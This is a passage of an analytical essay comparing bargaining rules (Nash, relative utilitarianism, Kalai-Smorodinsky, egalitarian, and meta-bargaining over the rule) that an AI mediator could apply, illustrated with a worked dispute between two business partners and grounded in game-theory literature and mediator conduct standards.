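Peitler makes a different objection, about what a rational person deciding for a group could prefer. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, and neither gets it without a decision. The Nash solution recommends a coin flip, since Nash allowed lotteries and this one gives both people an equal expected gain. But if the arbitrator's own preferences follow the standard theory of utility, the value of the flip is

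½u(a₁) + ½u(a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two ways of awarding the item. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it. A rational arbitrator may be indifferent between flipping the coin and awarding the item directly, but cannot strictly prefer the flip. The Nash solution requires exactly that preference, as does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Peitler's alternative is relative utilitarianism, with each party's ideal payoff setting the scale. That is the most the party could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. If I₁ and I₂ are the two ideal payoffs, the rule maximises

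(u₁ − d₁)/(I₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)/(I₂ − d₂).

Ana's ideal payoff is 95, a gain of 65 over court. Ben's is about 82.9, a gain of 72.9. At (70, 60), their gains as shares of these ideal gains add up to 40/65 + 50/72.9, or about 1.30. Giving Ana one more point adds 0.015 to her share but takes 0.027 from Ben's. Giving her one point less takes 0.015 from her share and adds only 0.008 to his. So relative utilitarianism also gives Ana the contracts and Ben the software.

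The argument for the rule resembles Nash's proof. Peitler measures each party's gain as a fraction of its ideal gain and supposes that the two best deals give gains of (1, x) and (x, 1). A fair arbitrator should rank these deals equally because they are mirror images. If lotteries become available, none can be better than these two deals, and any lottery between the two must be just as good. Every deal whose gains add up to 1 + x is therefore equally good, and these deals form a line. Any other bargaining problem fits inside a set of this shape, with its largest-sum deals on the line. Peitler then applies a weaker form of Nash's independence condition, under which removing deals must leave the choice unchanged only if both ideal payoffs stay the same. This weaker condition is enough to select the deals with the largest sum.

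Many people will still feel that the coin flip is fairer than giving the item to someone outright. Peitler thinks this feeling comes from things the theory should set aside. People may find it easier to lose a public coin flip than to be passed over, in which case the flip makes them better off and a rational arbitrator can prefer it. Peitler therefore suggests imagining a secret flip to test whether the equal chance has any value of its own. A coin is also a convenient way to break a tie, but that doesn't make flipping it better than choosing one of the tied options directly. And it prevents a biased arbitrator from rewarding a friend, which is irrelevant if the theory assumes an unbiased one.

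The secret flip is a good test, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who cares about fair chances can say that the loser of a secret flip had half a chance and the loser of a direct award had none, even if neither ever finds out. Economists have argued about this conflict since at least the 1960s. A mediator also can't set aside everything that Peitler does, because the parties see how it reaches its proposal and can't easily check an AI for bias. Peitler's argument allows a public flip for both of these reasons.

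Consent is a bigger difficulty, because a mediator, unlike an arbitrator, can't impose a deal. Under relative utilitarianism, giving the item to either person is a perfectly good outcome, but the person who gets nothing has no reason to agree. With a coin flip, both can expect to gain when they sign. Peitler faces a version of this problem in designing a procedure that leads parties to relative utilitarian deals, and limits the procedure to deals in which everyone gains.

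The coin flip objection does not apply to Ana and Ben, because their Nash solution involves no lottery. Relative utilitarianism does worst when the parties are dividing a single sum of money. As Peitler acknowledges, it treats every efficient split of a dollar between two risk-neutral people as equally good, including giving one of them the whole dollar. In the original dispute between the designer and her client, it would rank every payment from 4,000 to 7,000 equally. It also gives cautious people less than the Nash solution does. When the person with utility x and the person with utility √y divide $100, the cautious one gets only $25 under relative utilitarianism.

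## The case for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Relative utilitarianism adds up the parties' shares of their ideal gains, so it can leave one of them with nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the same shares but makes them equal. It picks the efficient deal at which

(u₁ − d₁)/(I₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(I₂ − d₂),

where I₁ and I₂ are again the ideal payoffs.

Ana could gain at most 65 points over court, and Ben at most 72.9. If each gets a fraction t of that, Ana ends up with 30 + 65t and Ben with 10 + 72.9t. On a graph, raising t moves them along a straight line from the disagreement point (30, 10) towards the ideal point (95, 82.9), where each would have his or her best deal at once. They can't get that far, but they can follow the line until it crosses the frontier, where

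10 + 72.9t = 200 − 2(30 + 65t).

This gives t ≈ 0.64, so each party gets 64% of their own ideal gain. Ana ends up with 71.7 points and Ben with 56.7. She gets all of the contracts and about an eighteenth of the software. Under the Nash solution, she gets 62% of her ideal gain and he gets 69% of his.

Howard Raiffa proposed this rule in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute, as Roth recounts in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979). Kalai and Smorodinsky proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) that it is the only rule that meets four particular conditions. They presented these as conditions on how the players behave, so the rule, like Nash's, has served as both a prediction and advice.

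### How a better set of deals can hurt someone

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to how the Nash solution responds to new opportunities. Suppose Carol and Dan get nothing without a deal, and their frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0), with Carol's payoff first. The Nash solution gives them 75 each. Then a deal worth 100 to Carol and 70 to Dan becomes possible. Since they can mix deals, the frontier now runs straight from (0, 100) to (100, 70).

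Dan's opportunities have improved. If Carol insists on 75, he can now get 77.5 instead of 75, and if she insists on 100, he can get 70 instead of nothing. But the product of their gains is now largest when Carol gets 100 and Dan gets 70, so the Nash solution cuts his payoff from 75 to 70. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both payoffs rise from 75 to 76.9.

*A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods* (2014) follows both solutions as the new deal, (100, p), becomes better for Dan. With Carol and Dan's numbers, the results are:

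| Dan's payoff p in the new deal | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | (75, 75) | (75, 75) |
| 50 to 60 | Between (75, 75) and the new deal | (75, 75) |
| 60 to 66.7 | The new deal | (75, 75) |
| 66.7 to 100 | The new deal | More than 75 for both |

Dan does worst under the Nash solution when p is 60, where he loses 15 points. A defender of Nash can reply that Carol gets a third more while Dan gets only a fifth less, and that he had no special right to 75. But a mediator has a practical reason to side with Dan, because it needs the parties to suggest new options and he won't mention one that he expects to lower his payoff.

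### Monotonicity in place of independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced the independence condition with monotonicity. Monotonicity, as Kıbrıs (2008) states it in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, means that adding deals should never hurt a party if the other party's ideal payoff stays the same. Carol's ideal payoff stayed at 100, so Dan should not have lost anything.

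In the lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions*, Demuynck (2026) proves that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets all four conditions. The proof needs only a weaker form of monotonicity, which applies only when both ideal payoffs stay the same. To follow the proof with Ana and Ben, we can choose units in which court is worth 0 to each of them and each one's ideal gain is 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal is then (0.64, 0.64).

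If the only possible deals were court, Ana's ideal deal (1, 0), Ben's ideal deal (0, 1), the deal at (0.64, 0.64) and every mixture of these, the set would be symmetric. Any rule that meets the conditions would then have to choose equal gains, and by efficiency those gains would be 0.64 each. Adding back all the other deals that Ana and Ben could reach leaves both ideal gains at 1, so by monotonicity neither partner can end up with less than 0.64. Since (0.64, 0.64) lies on the full frontier, neither can get more unless the other gets less, so the rule must choose that deal.

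Nash's proof starts with more deals than the bargaining problem contains and removes the extras, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky proof starts with fewer and adds the rest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity because adding deals without changing the ideal point doesn't move the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. The line can therefore only cross the frontier at the same place or further out.

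The solution does meet a weaker form of independence. Peitler points out that removing unchosen deals changes neither this solution nor Nash's if both ideal payoffs stay the same. Monotonicity is similarly limited, since a new deal that raises Carol's ideal payoff can reduce Dan's share. This gives Carol a reason to propose extreme deals.

### Equal gains and equal sacrifices

The best argument for using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in a dispute is that it treats gains and sacrifices the same way. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over $5 million in savings on ingredients. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered much less to it, so it needed more dollars to get the same benefit. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the larger company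 could easily give up the $4 million. The first argument equalises gains and the second equalises sacrifices, and each party chose the one that favoured it.

When the frontier is a straight line, the Nash solution gives each party half of its ideal gain, so each also sacrifices half. When the frontier bends, the parties can get different fractions of their ideal gains. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea share a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe wants only two-thirds. The Nash solution gives them half each, which is 75% of what Abe wants and 50% of what Bea wants. If we apply Nash's conditions to sacrifices instead of gains, Abe gets a third of the serving and Bea gets two-thirds.

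The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Abe 40% of the serving and Bea 60%. Each gets 60% of what they wanted and gives up 40%, so it makes no difference whether they count what they get or what they give up. Relative utilitarianism also passes this test, but it would give Abe all he wants and Bea the remaining third. Nalebuff shows that, under a weakened version of Nash's conditions, any efficient rule that passes must choose a deal that lies between these two solutions. For Ana and Ben, that range runs from (70, 60) to (71.7, 56.7), so the choice among these rules hardly matters to them.

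Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, gives a stronger reason to choose this particular rule. An arbitrator might think equal gains and equal losses from the ideal are both fair, and be unable to choose between them. A modest compromise is to guarantee each party at least the smaller of its payoffs under the two principles. In the points on their forms, equal gains would give Ana 73.3 and equal losses would give her 70.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her 71.7, which meets this guarantee. The Nash solution gives her 70, less than either principle would.

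For two parties, Rachmilevitch proves that no scale-invariant rule other than Kalai-Smorodinsky always keeps this promise. If the units are chosen so that the two ideal gains are equal, then equal gains, equal losses and equal fractions all lead to the same deal, and the arbitrator must choose that deal to keep the promise. Scale invariance then requires the same deal in the original units.

The philosopher David Gauthier reached much the same rule. In his theory, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains it, rational people first claim the most they could get, then settle where the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Ana would give up 23.3 of the 65 points she could have gained and Ben 26.2 of his 72.9, which is 36% for each. A mediator can explain that to both of them in a sentence. The Nash deal, in which Ana concedes 38% and Ben 31%, would be harder to justify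 to her, because the mediator would have to explain that she should accept it for the larger product of their gains.

### Best cases that nobody expects

Ana will never get 95 points, because Ben would have to accept a deal no better for him than court, and he has no reason to. So it seems odd that this figure should affect what she gets. The disagreement point describes what will happen if the talks fail, as Nalebuff acknowledges, whereas the parties usually can't both reach their ideals.

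The licence that forbids Ana to own any of the software shows how much the ideal payoffs matter. Without it, the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal would have given her only an eighteenth of the software. The licence lowers her ideal payoff from 95 to 70 and moves the deal from (71.7, 56.7) to about (60.5, 65.5). She loses her share of the software and also about 14% of the contracts, to which the licence doesn't apply. The Nash solution stays at (70, 60). Supporters of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can say that Ana's prospects have become worse, but a loss of 11 points seems a lot for options she was never going to get.

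Nalebuff replies that the ideal point works as "a beacon and a boundary". Advisers on negotiation tell people to concentrate on their goals instead of their fallbacks, and people do judge an offer by what they are giving up. He also limits the ideal to deals that the other side would accept, because a sacrifice measured from an impossible demand would be artificially large. Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Kalai and Robert Rosenthal that drops this limit, which would make both partners' ideals 100 and move the deal to about (69.2, 60.4). So a mediator using this rule has to tell the parties which ideal it uses.

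Experiments don't settle whether people think this way. Roth notes that Helmut Crott proposed the same rule in 1971 because of experimental results. *The Bargaining Problem Revisited* draws on other experiments to argue that bargainers sometimes work from a "minimum utility point", and so reach deals that neither this solution nor Nash's predicts. Nalebuff cites two more experiments with conflicting results. In one, people who divided tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. In the other, eight of nine results were at or near equal gains.

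### Would the parties get there by themselves?

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, objects to Gauthier's search for principles of rational bargaining that apply in any setting. Binmore thinks there are none, because the outcome depends on how the parties negotiate. The economist Hervé Moulin designed a game in which self-interested players reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but it begins with an auction for the right to propose a deal and needs a referee to run a lottery. Binmore calls its rules "unnatural" and asks where the referee came from and why anyone would obey.

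In a mediation, the parties might well agree to a referee, but they could still walk out before the lottery. So a mediator that proposes this solution can't easily claim that the parties would have reached the same deal by haggling. In theory, Ben could hold out for the Nash deal and get 60 points instead of 56.7, but he would have to think the extra 3.3 points worth the delay and the risk of ending up in court with 10.

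Bargaining theory may also support different rules in different settings. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which division a society could most easily maintain as a norm when people can impose something else at a cost. The answer may be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about those costs.

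### Three or more parties

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can fail badly with three parties. Suppose three siblings inherit a house that either Eva or Finn can have, and they can draw lots for it. Gina gets everything she wants if the other two settle. If each sibling's ideal gain is 1, the two possible deals give Eva, Finn and Gina (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1). A fair draw gives Eva and Finn an even chance of the house and gives Gina her full 1. But the rule requires all three to get the same fraction of their ideal gain, and no settlement does that, so the rule leaves them at the disagreement point, with nothing.

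If Gina can throw away part of her gain, the rule selects (½, ½, ½). Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) give a three-person example with this result in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*. The result is still wasteful, because Gina could have 1 without making the others worse off.

Roth proved that no other rule can fix this while keeping efficiency, symmetry and even the weaker form of monotonicity. In the siblings' dispute, any efficient deal gives Gina 1. If the set is enlarged to include every deal in which nobody gains more than 1 and the three gains total at most 2, it becomes symmetric, so an efficient, symmetric rule must give each sibling ⅔. All three ideal payoffs are unchanged, so under monotonicity Gina's payoff should not fall, but it falls from 1 to ⅔. No scale-invariant rule can always keep Rachmilevitch's promise for three or more parties either.

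One way out is to raise the smallest fraction as high as possible, then raise the next smallest, and so on. This is the lexicographic maxmin rule in Goel and Krishnaswamy's title, and it gives the siblings (½, ½, 1). It is efficient, so by Roth's theorem it has to give up monotonicity. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to make machine learning fairer to different groups, stops after the first step. It chooses the outcome that maximises

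the smallest of (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(Iᵢ − dᵢ) over all groups i,

and warns that with more than two groups this can produce several answers, or wasteful ones. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) keeps the weaker form of monotonicity instead. Its rule first gives each of n parties an nth of its ideal payoff and then divides what remains equally, but it guarantees only that no other deal would make everyone better off at once. That would still allow (½, ½, ½), since Eva and Finn can't both get more.

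### Equal fractions and unequal benefits

These difficulties don't affect Ana and Ben, because there are only two of them. But 64% of her ideal gain may matter far more to her than 64% of his does to him. Binmore thinks any ethical decision between people has to compare what they gain, so he denies that the Nash solution has any merit as a standard of fairness. The same argument applies to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes no such comparison either.

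## The case for the egalitarian solution

The egalitarian solution does compare what people gain. It picks the best deal at which both parties gain the same amount over the disagreement point:

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂.

Ehud Kalai proposed the egalitarian solution in 1977. Kıbrıs describes it as making the smaller of the two gains as large as possible.

If g is the gain that Ana and Ben share, she ends up with 30 + g and he ends up with 10 + g. This deal is on the frontier when

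10 + g = 200 − 2(30 + g),

so g is about 43.3 and the deal is (73.3, 53.3). Ana gets all of the contracts and a ninth of the software.

The name "egalitarian" is a little misleading, because Ana finishes 20 points ahead of Ben, as she would in court. A deal that equalised their outcomes would give them 63.6 points each, but Ana would gain only 33.6 from settling while Ben would gain 53.6. A mediator using this rule should therefore promise the parties an equal benefit from settling, since their outcomes may be far from equal.

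### New options never hurt anyone

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the licence that forbids Ana to own any software moved the deal to (60.5, 65.5). If the licensor dropped the ban, the deal would return to (71.7, 56.7) and Ben would lose almost 9 points, so he would have a good reason not to tell the mediator that the licensor might agree to drop it.

Under the egalitarian solution, he could safely mention it. Ana can gain at most 40 points while the ban is in force, so equal gains put the partners at (70, 50). Dropping the ban gives each of them another 3.3 points. The egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity, which *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) summarises as "if more options become available, no one should get hurt". Neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has this property.

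Kıbrıs proves that the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity and three milder conditions: symmetry, translation invariance and weak efficiency. Translation invariance means that adding the same number to all of one party's utilities doesn't change the deal. Weak efficiency means that no other deal would make both parties better off.

In Ana and Ben's case, translation invariance lets us score the court outcome as zero for both partners. Suppose they could reach only the deals in which neither gains more than 43.3 points. These deals form a square on a graph, so by symmetry the rule must choose equal gains, and by weak efficiency those gains are 43.3 each. As in the Kalai-Smorodinsky proof, adding back the other deals can't make either partner worse off, so the rule must choose the same deal from the full set.

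Scale invariance includes translation invariance, so the same result implies that a scale-invariant rule that met the other conditions would have to be the egalitarian solution. But the egalitarian solution isn't scale invariant, so no rule can be scale invariant and also meet the other conditions.

Another problem with the deal at (70, 50) is that it makes Ben throw away a sixth of the software. With the ban in force, he could have 60 points without reducing Ana's gain, but then their gains wouldn't be strictly equal. The mediator could fix this by raising the smaller gain as far as possible and then letting the other party keep whatever is left, which gives (70, 60). But dropping the ban would then take Ben from 60 to 53.3, so this fix violates strong monotonicity. A mediator should probably accept that, since few people would agree to destroy part of an asset for the sake of equality.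 The problem doesn't arise when the parties can always trade a loss for one against a gain for the other, as in the original dispute.

### Settling in stages

Kalai also showed that the rule suits negotiations that proceed in steps. Suppose Ana and Ben are waiting for a valuation of the software and want an interim agreement in case the talks collapse. They provisionally halve the software and divide only the contracts. To gain equally, Ana takes about 68% of the contracts, and both partners end up 32.7 points above court. When the talks resume, the interim agreement replaces court as the disagreement point. Each partner then gains another 10.6 points, which brings them to (73.3, 53.3), the same deal they would have reached by settling everything at once.

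The Nash solution doesn't have this property. If the mediator applies it to the interim contract, Ana gets six-sevenths of the contracts and the result is (75, 35.7). Applying it again from there leads to about (78.6, 42.9), whereas a single negotiation would have led to (70, 60). Ben would lose about 17 points by signing the interim contract, so he would be wise to refuse, and both partners would still risk going to court in the meantime.

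Suppose two parties don't know whether some extra deals will become possible. A bargaining rule should let them sign an interim contract that improves on disagreement for both and doesn't affect the final deal, whichever way the uncertainty resolves. Rachmilevitch shows that only the proportional solutions meet this requirement along with three mild conditions. These solutions always divide the gains in the same ratio, such as two to one, and the egalitarian solution is the one with a ratio of one to one. However, the parties must be willing to reopen the interim contract, and people who have already settled part of a dispute may not be.

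### Equal benefit and priority

The moral argument for the rule is based on the parties' cooperation. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extend the rule to larger groups on the principle that people who cooperate should receive "equal compensation for this cooperation". Nalebuff's argument for halving a sum of money also applies, since Ana and Ben can avoid court only if both agree.

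A second argument is that the party who gains least should have priority. At the Nash deal, Ana gains 40 points and Ben 50. Moving to equal gains takes 6.7 points from Ben and gives Ana only 3.3, so the total falls. Someone who cares most about the smaller gain will accept that loss. But the egalitarian solution would still equalize gains if Ben lost ten points for every point Ana gained, and many people would think that gives Ana too much priority.

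Economists often compare this priority with John Rawls's principle that inequalities in a society should benefit its worst-off members. But Rawls was concerned with people's whole position in life, whereas the egalitarian solution depends only on what they gain from this deal. If Ben is much poorer than Ana, the rule gives him no extra help for that reason.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf defends the egalitarian solution in *Strategic Justice*. A reply, *Convention correlation and consistency* (2021), supports his criticism of arguments for the Nash solution but finds potential weaknesses in the case for equal gains.

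### Halving Ben's points

All of these arguments assume that a point for Ana is worth the same as a point for Ben. Suppose Ben's points add up to 50 instead of 100, with 20 for the contracts, 30 for the software and 5 for court. His preferences are the same as before, and so are the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals. The egalitarian deal changes a good deal:

| Total of Ben's points | What Ana gets | Ana's points | Ben's points, on the original scale |
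|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Five-sixths of the contracts | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| 100 | The contracts and a ninth of the software | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| 200 | The contracts and two-fifths of the software | 82 | 36 |

When Ben's points are halved, he appears to gain less from any deal, so the rule gives him more of the business to match Ana's gain. Doubling his points has the opposite effect. The rule therefore gives more to people who are harder to please, which is a problem for the moral case even if both parties report their points honestly and the points are comparable.

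Any efficient deal that benefits both partners is the egalitarian deal in some units. If 50 of Ben's points count for as much as 40 of Ana's, equal gains lead to the Nash deal. If their ideal gains count as equal, equal gains lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, Myerson (1977) proved that any rule meeting four conditions, one of them about sequences of bargaining problems, must equalise gains on some scale of utility. The mediator still has to decide which scale is right.

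### Money, hours and points

Money is the usual unit for comparing the parties' utilities. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes between reading the utilities in a bargaining problem as "meaningless numbers", which nobody has any reason to equalise, and reading them as measures of what each party would pay.

The second reading makes equal gains meaningful, but it can produce strange divisions when the parties have no cash to compensate each other. Suppose an asset is worth $300,000 to one person and $100,000 to another, and they get nothing without a deal. Equal gains give the first person a quarter of it and the second three-quarters, worth $75,000 to each. This may seem reasonable if the first person would pay more only because they are richer, but it seems perverse if they would pay more because their livelihood depends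 on the asset, and the dollar figures don't distinguish the two cases. Rachmilevitch suggests that scale invariance, which would give them half each, can be a principle of justice here because it prevents one person's share from depending on how intensely the other wants the asset.

Requiring equal gains in money can also reduce the total gain when people know only their own values. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag, 2025) considers a seller who has no use for an item and a buyer whose value for it is private. If the seller knew that value, charging half of it would give them equal gains and waste nothing. But suppose the seller knows only that the chance of the buyer valuing the item at p or more is 1/p, for every p from 1 up to some maximum. Doubling the price then halves the chance of a sale, so the seller expects to earn 1 at any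 price in that range.

No procedure that gives the buyer a reason to tell the truth can earn the seller more than 1, so if the expected gains must be equal, they can total at most 2. If the buyer's maximum value is a million, giving the item away would create an expected gain of about 14.8, all of it for the buyer. Babaioff and colleagues recommend equalising the parties' fractions of their ideal gains instead, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. They prove that a truthful procedure can always do this while keeping at least half of the largest total gain any truthful procedure could achieve.

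Time is an attractive unit for comparing gains because everyone has the same number of hours in a day. It could suit partners dividing night shifts or parents dividing school runs. But an hour saved may mean paid work for one person and rest for another, and counting hours leaves out how unpleasant a task is.

Points are easier to collect and cover everything on the form. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gives a theoretical basis for the similar scale that relative utilitarians use. The main weakness of such a scale is that the strength of a preference depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the form also includes the company's name, which is Ben's surname and will stay his whether or not they settle. If he gives the name 50 of his 100 points, he has 20 left for the contracts and 30 for the software. That is the first row of the table above, so Ben would receive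 a sixth of the contracts because of an item nobody disputes.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, develop Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest difference a person can notice as a unit of utility. They want to add utilities, but a mediator could in principle equalise the number of noticeable improvements each party gets. Someone with finer perception would notice more improvements from the same share of an asset, so the egalitarian solution would give that person less.

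A mediator that does not trust any of these units can still offer a more modest guarantee, that each party will get at least the smaller of its payoffs from the deal with equal gains and from a deal with the largest total. Rachmilevitch reports that, for two parties, the Nash solution is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule that always keeps this promise. Scale invariance means the promise holds whatever the right units turn out to be. If the mediator also counts equal losses from the parties' ideal payoffs as a fair standard, the looser guarantee allows any efficient deal between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

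On Ana and Ben's original forms, the three classic solutions differ by at most a ninth of the software. Halving Ben's points changes Ana's score under the egalitarian solution by 15 points, while switching from the egalitarian solution to Nash changes it by only 3.3. The table below compares all four rules, where splitting the difference means giving each party half of each asset. Splitting the difference meets several of the conditions only because it does not depend on what the parties want.

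| | Split the difference | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points (Ana, Ben) | (50, 50) | (70, 60) | (71.7, 56.7) | (73.3, 53.3) |
| Gains over court | (20, 40) | (40, 50) | (41.7, 46.7) | (43.3, 43.3) |
| Information needed | List of assets | Preferences and disagreement point | As for Nash, plus ideal payoffs | As for Nash, plus a common unit |
| Never worse than court | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
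| Efficiency | No | Yes | Yes, for two parties | Weak form only |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Only if ideal payoffs stay the same | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | Yes | No | No | Yes |

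## The case for letting the parties choose the rule

A mediator could also have no built-in rule and let Ana and Ben decide what counts as a good division. It is their company, and they have to live with the result. They may also know things that a points form leaves out, such as who found the clients or who worked unpaid in the first year.

### Self-determination

Mediators' professional standards strongly support this view. In the United States, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution put party self-determination first. They bar anyone from pressuring a party into a decision, and they require that each party be able to make "free and informed choices" about both the procedure and the terms. Ana and Ben may therefore halve both assets if they want to, although she would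 get 20 points less and he would get 10 less than in the deal at (70, 60). A mediator can point out this loss but shouldn't stop them.

The standards also forbid mediators to undermine self-determination to raise the settlement rate, a target developers might easily tune an AI mediator for. They also forbid favouring a party because of that party's values or beliefs. If Ana believes in equal gains and Ben doesn't, a mediator with the egalitarian solution built in arguably favours Ana because of her beliefs.

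These standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them. The State Bar of Michigan's *Proposed Revisions to Michigan Mediator Standards of Conduct I and II* would let courts drop a mediator from their lists for a breach, but would not let a party sue for damages.

Mediators disagree about how far they may go in shaping the terms. A facilitative mediator asks questions, helps the parties explain their interests and leaves them to come up with the options. An evaluative mediator also gives opinions, such as what a court would probably decide or what settlement would be sensible. When talks stall, some mediators make a "mediator's proposal", giving both parties the same terms to accept or reject in private. If either refuses, the mediator reports only that there is no deal, so a party that said yes hasn't revealed a concession. Mediators often propose terms they think both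 sides will accept, which may not be the terms they consider fair. Ana and Ben could both accept many different terms, since much of the frontier is better than court for both of them.

### Drafting terms without a rule

An AI can help in a mediation without suggesting terms. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* (2026) describes a dispute over three highway contracts with a record of more than 60,000 pages. The mediator used AI to sort the record and find issues on which the two sides were closer than they sounded, then prepared up to ten questions for each side, which the parties could amend. A $34 million claim settled for $20 million after two days of mediation. The article leaves "nuanced value judgments about fairness" to the human mediator.

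Once an AI drafts terms, though, it can hardly avoid dividing the benefit, even if it suggests only a small trade. Suppose Ana and Ben start from half of each asset, and the mediator proposes that Ben give Ana a tenth of the contracts in return for some software. The trade helps both of them if he gets between about 7% and 23% of the software. Ana gets almost all the benefit at 7%, about 5 points, and Ben gets almost all of it at 23%, about 10 points. Even trading a tenth for a tenth gives her 4 points and him 2. To stay out of the division, the mediator would have to tell them only that a good trade exists and let them negotiate the rate.

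Instructions to be neutral don't solve this problem. Hale and Gratch told their LLM mediator to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement", but they also listed "unreasonable demands" among the reasons to step in. A mediator needs some standard to recognise such demands. They paid their human mediators a bonus that rose with the parties' joint gains, which gave the mediators a reason to prefer a larger total however the parties shared it.

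Parties also give a neutral's suggestion more weight than an opponent's. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* argues that people reasonably rely on a mediator's assessment because the mediator represents nobody. On this argument, a lawyer acting as mediator isn't allowed even the slight exaggeration permitted when negotiating for a client. A draft from an AI mediator could carry similar weight, and a party who doesn't know which rule produced it can't make an informed choice about whether to accept it.

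The mediator could describe the rules and let the parties pick one, since self-determination covers the process as well as the outcome. But if it shows Ana and Ben what each rule would give them, Ana will prefer the egalitarian solution, which gives her 73.3 points, and Ben will prefer the Nash solution, which gives him 60. Hiding the results may make it easier for them to agree on a rule, but they won't know what they are agreeing to.

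### Bargaining over the rule

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) studies what happens when each party backs a different rule. In its procedure, each party names a rule and demands the payoff that rule would give it. If the two demands are incompatible, the procedure removes every deal that would give either party more than it demanded. The parties then apply their rules to the remaining deals, and the process repeats.

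The parties may name only rules that are efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and sensitive to risk in the way the Nash solution is. This excludes the egalitarian solution, so suppose Ana backs Kalai-Smorodinsky and Ben backs Nash. She demands 71.7 and he demands 60, which they can't both get. The first cut lowers Ana's ideal payoff from 95 to 71.7 and Ben's from 82.9 to 60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives her 70.6, and 70.2 after another cut. Ben keeps demanding 60, because removing deals other than the Nash solution never changes the Nash solution. The process converges on (70, 60), the same result as if Ana had backed Nash from the start.

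If both partners had backed Kalai-Smorodinsky, Ben would have received 56.7, and he could have raised that to 60 by switching to Nash. Van Damme proves that Nash is the only permitted rule that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that when both parties back it, neither gains by switching. Trockel reaches a similar result in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002), using a different game that permits every rule and any number of parties.

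Van Damme's procedure leads the parties to choose the Nash solution, but other procedures lead them to different rules. Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution survives. Chun's version could produce inefficient deals, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) fixes some of its faults while still selecting the same solution. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies the procedure again so that only the egalitarian solution survives. In a game by Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), the players reach the Nash solution if they can never revise their claims and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they always can. A mediator that lets the parties bargain over the rule therefore still has to choose a procedure, and that choice can decide which rule they end up with.

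A mediator could also guarantee each party the smaller of its payoffs under the two rules, then apply both rules again with those payoffs as the new disagreement point. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analyse a procedure that keeps improving the disagreement point in this way until it reaches the frontier. If Ana backs the egalitarian solution and Ben backs Nash, both rules give her at least 70 and him at least 53.3. Starting from (70, 53.3), the rules give (72.2, 55.6) and (71.7, 56.7), which are much closer together. Further rounds lead to (72, 56).

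That is a good way to settle a small, sincere disagreement, but it is easy to abuse. Suppose Ana says that a fair rule would give her the whole benefit of settling, while Ben still backs the Nash solution. Under her rule, he never gets more than the 10 points he would get in court, so his guarantee stays at 10. Her guarantee rises from 70 to 82.5, then to 88.8, and eventually to 95. The mediator could ban such lopsided rules, but it would then have to decide for itself which rules are reasonable.

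### Compromising without rewarding unfair demands

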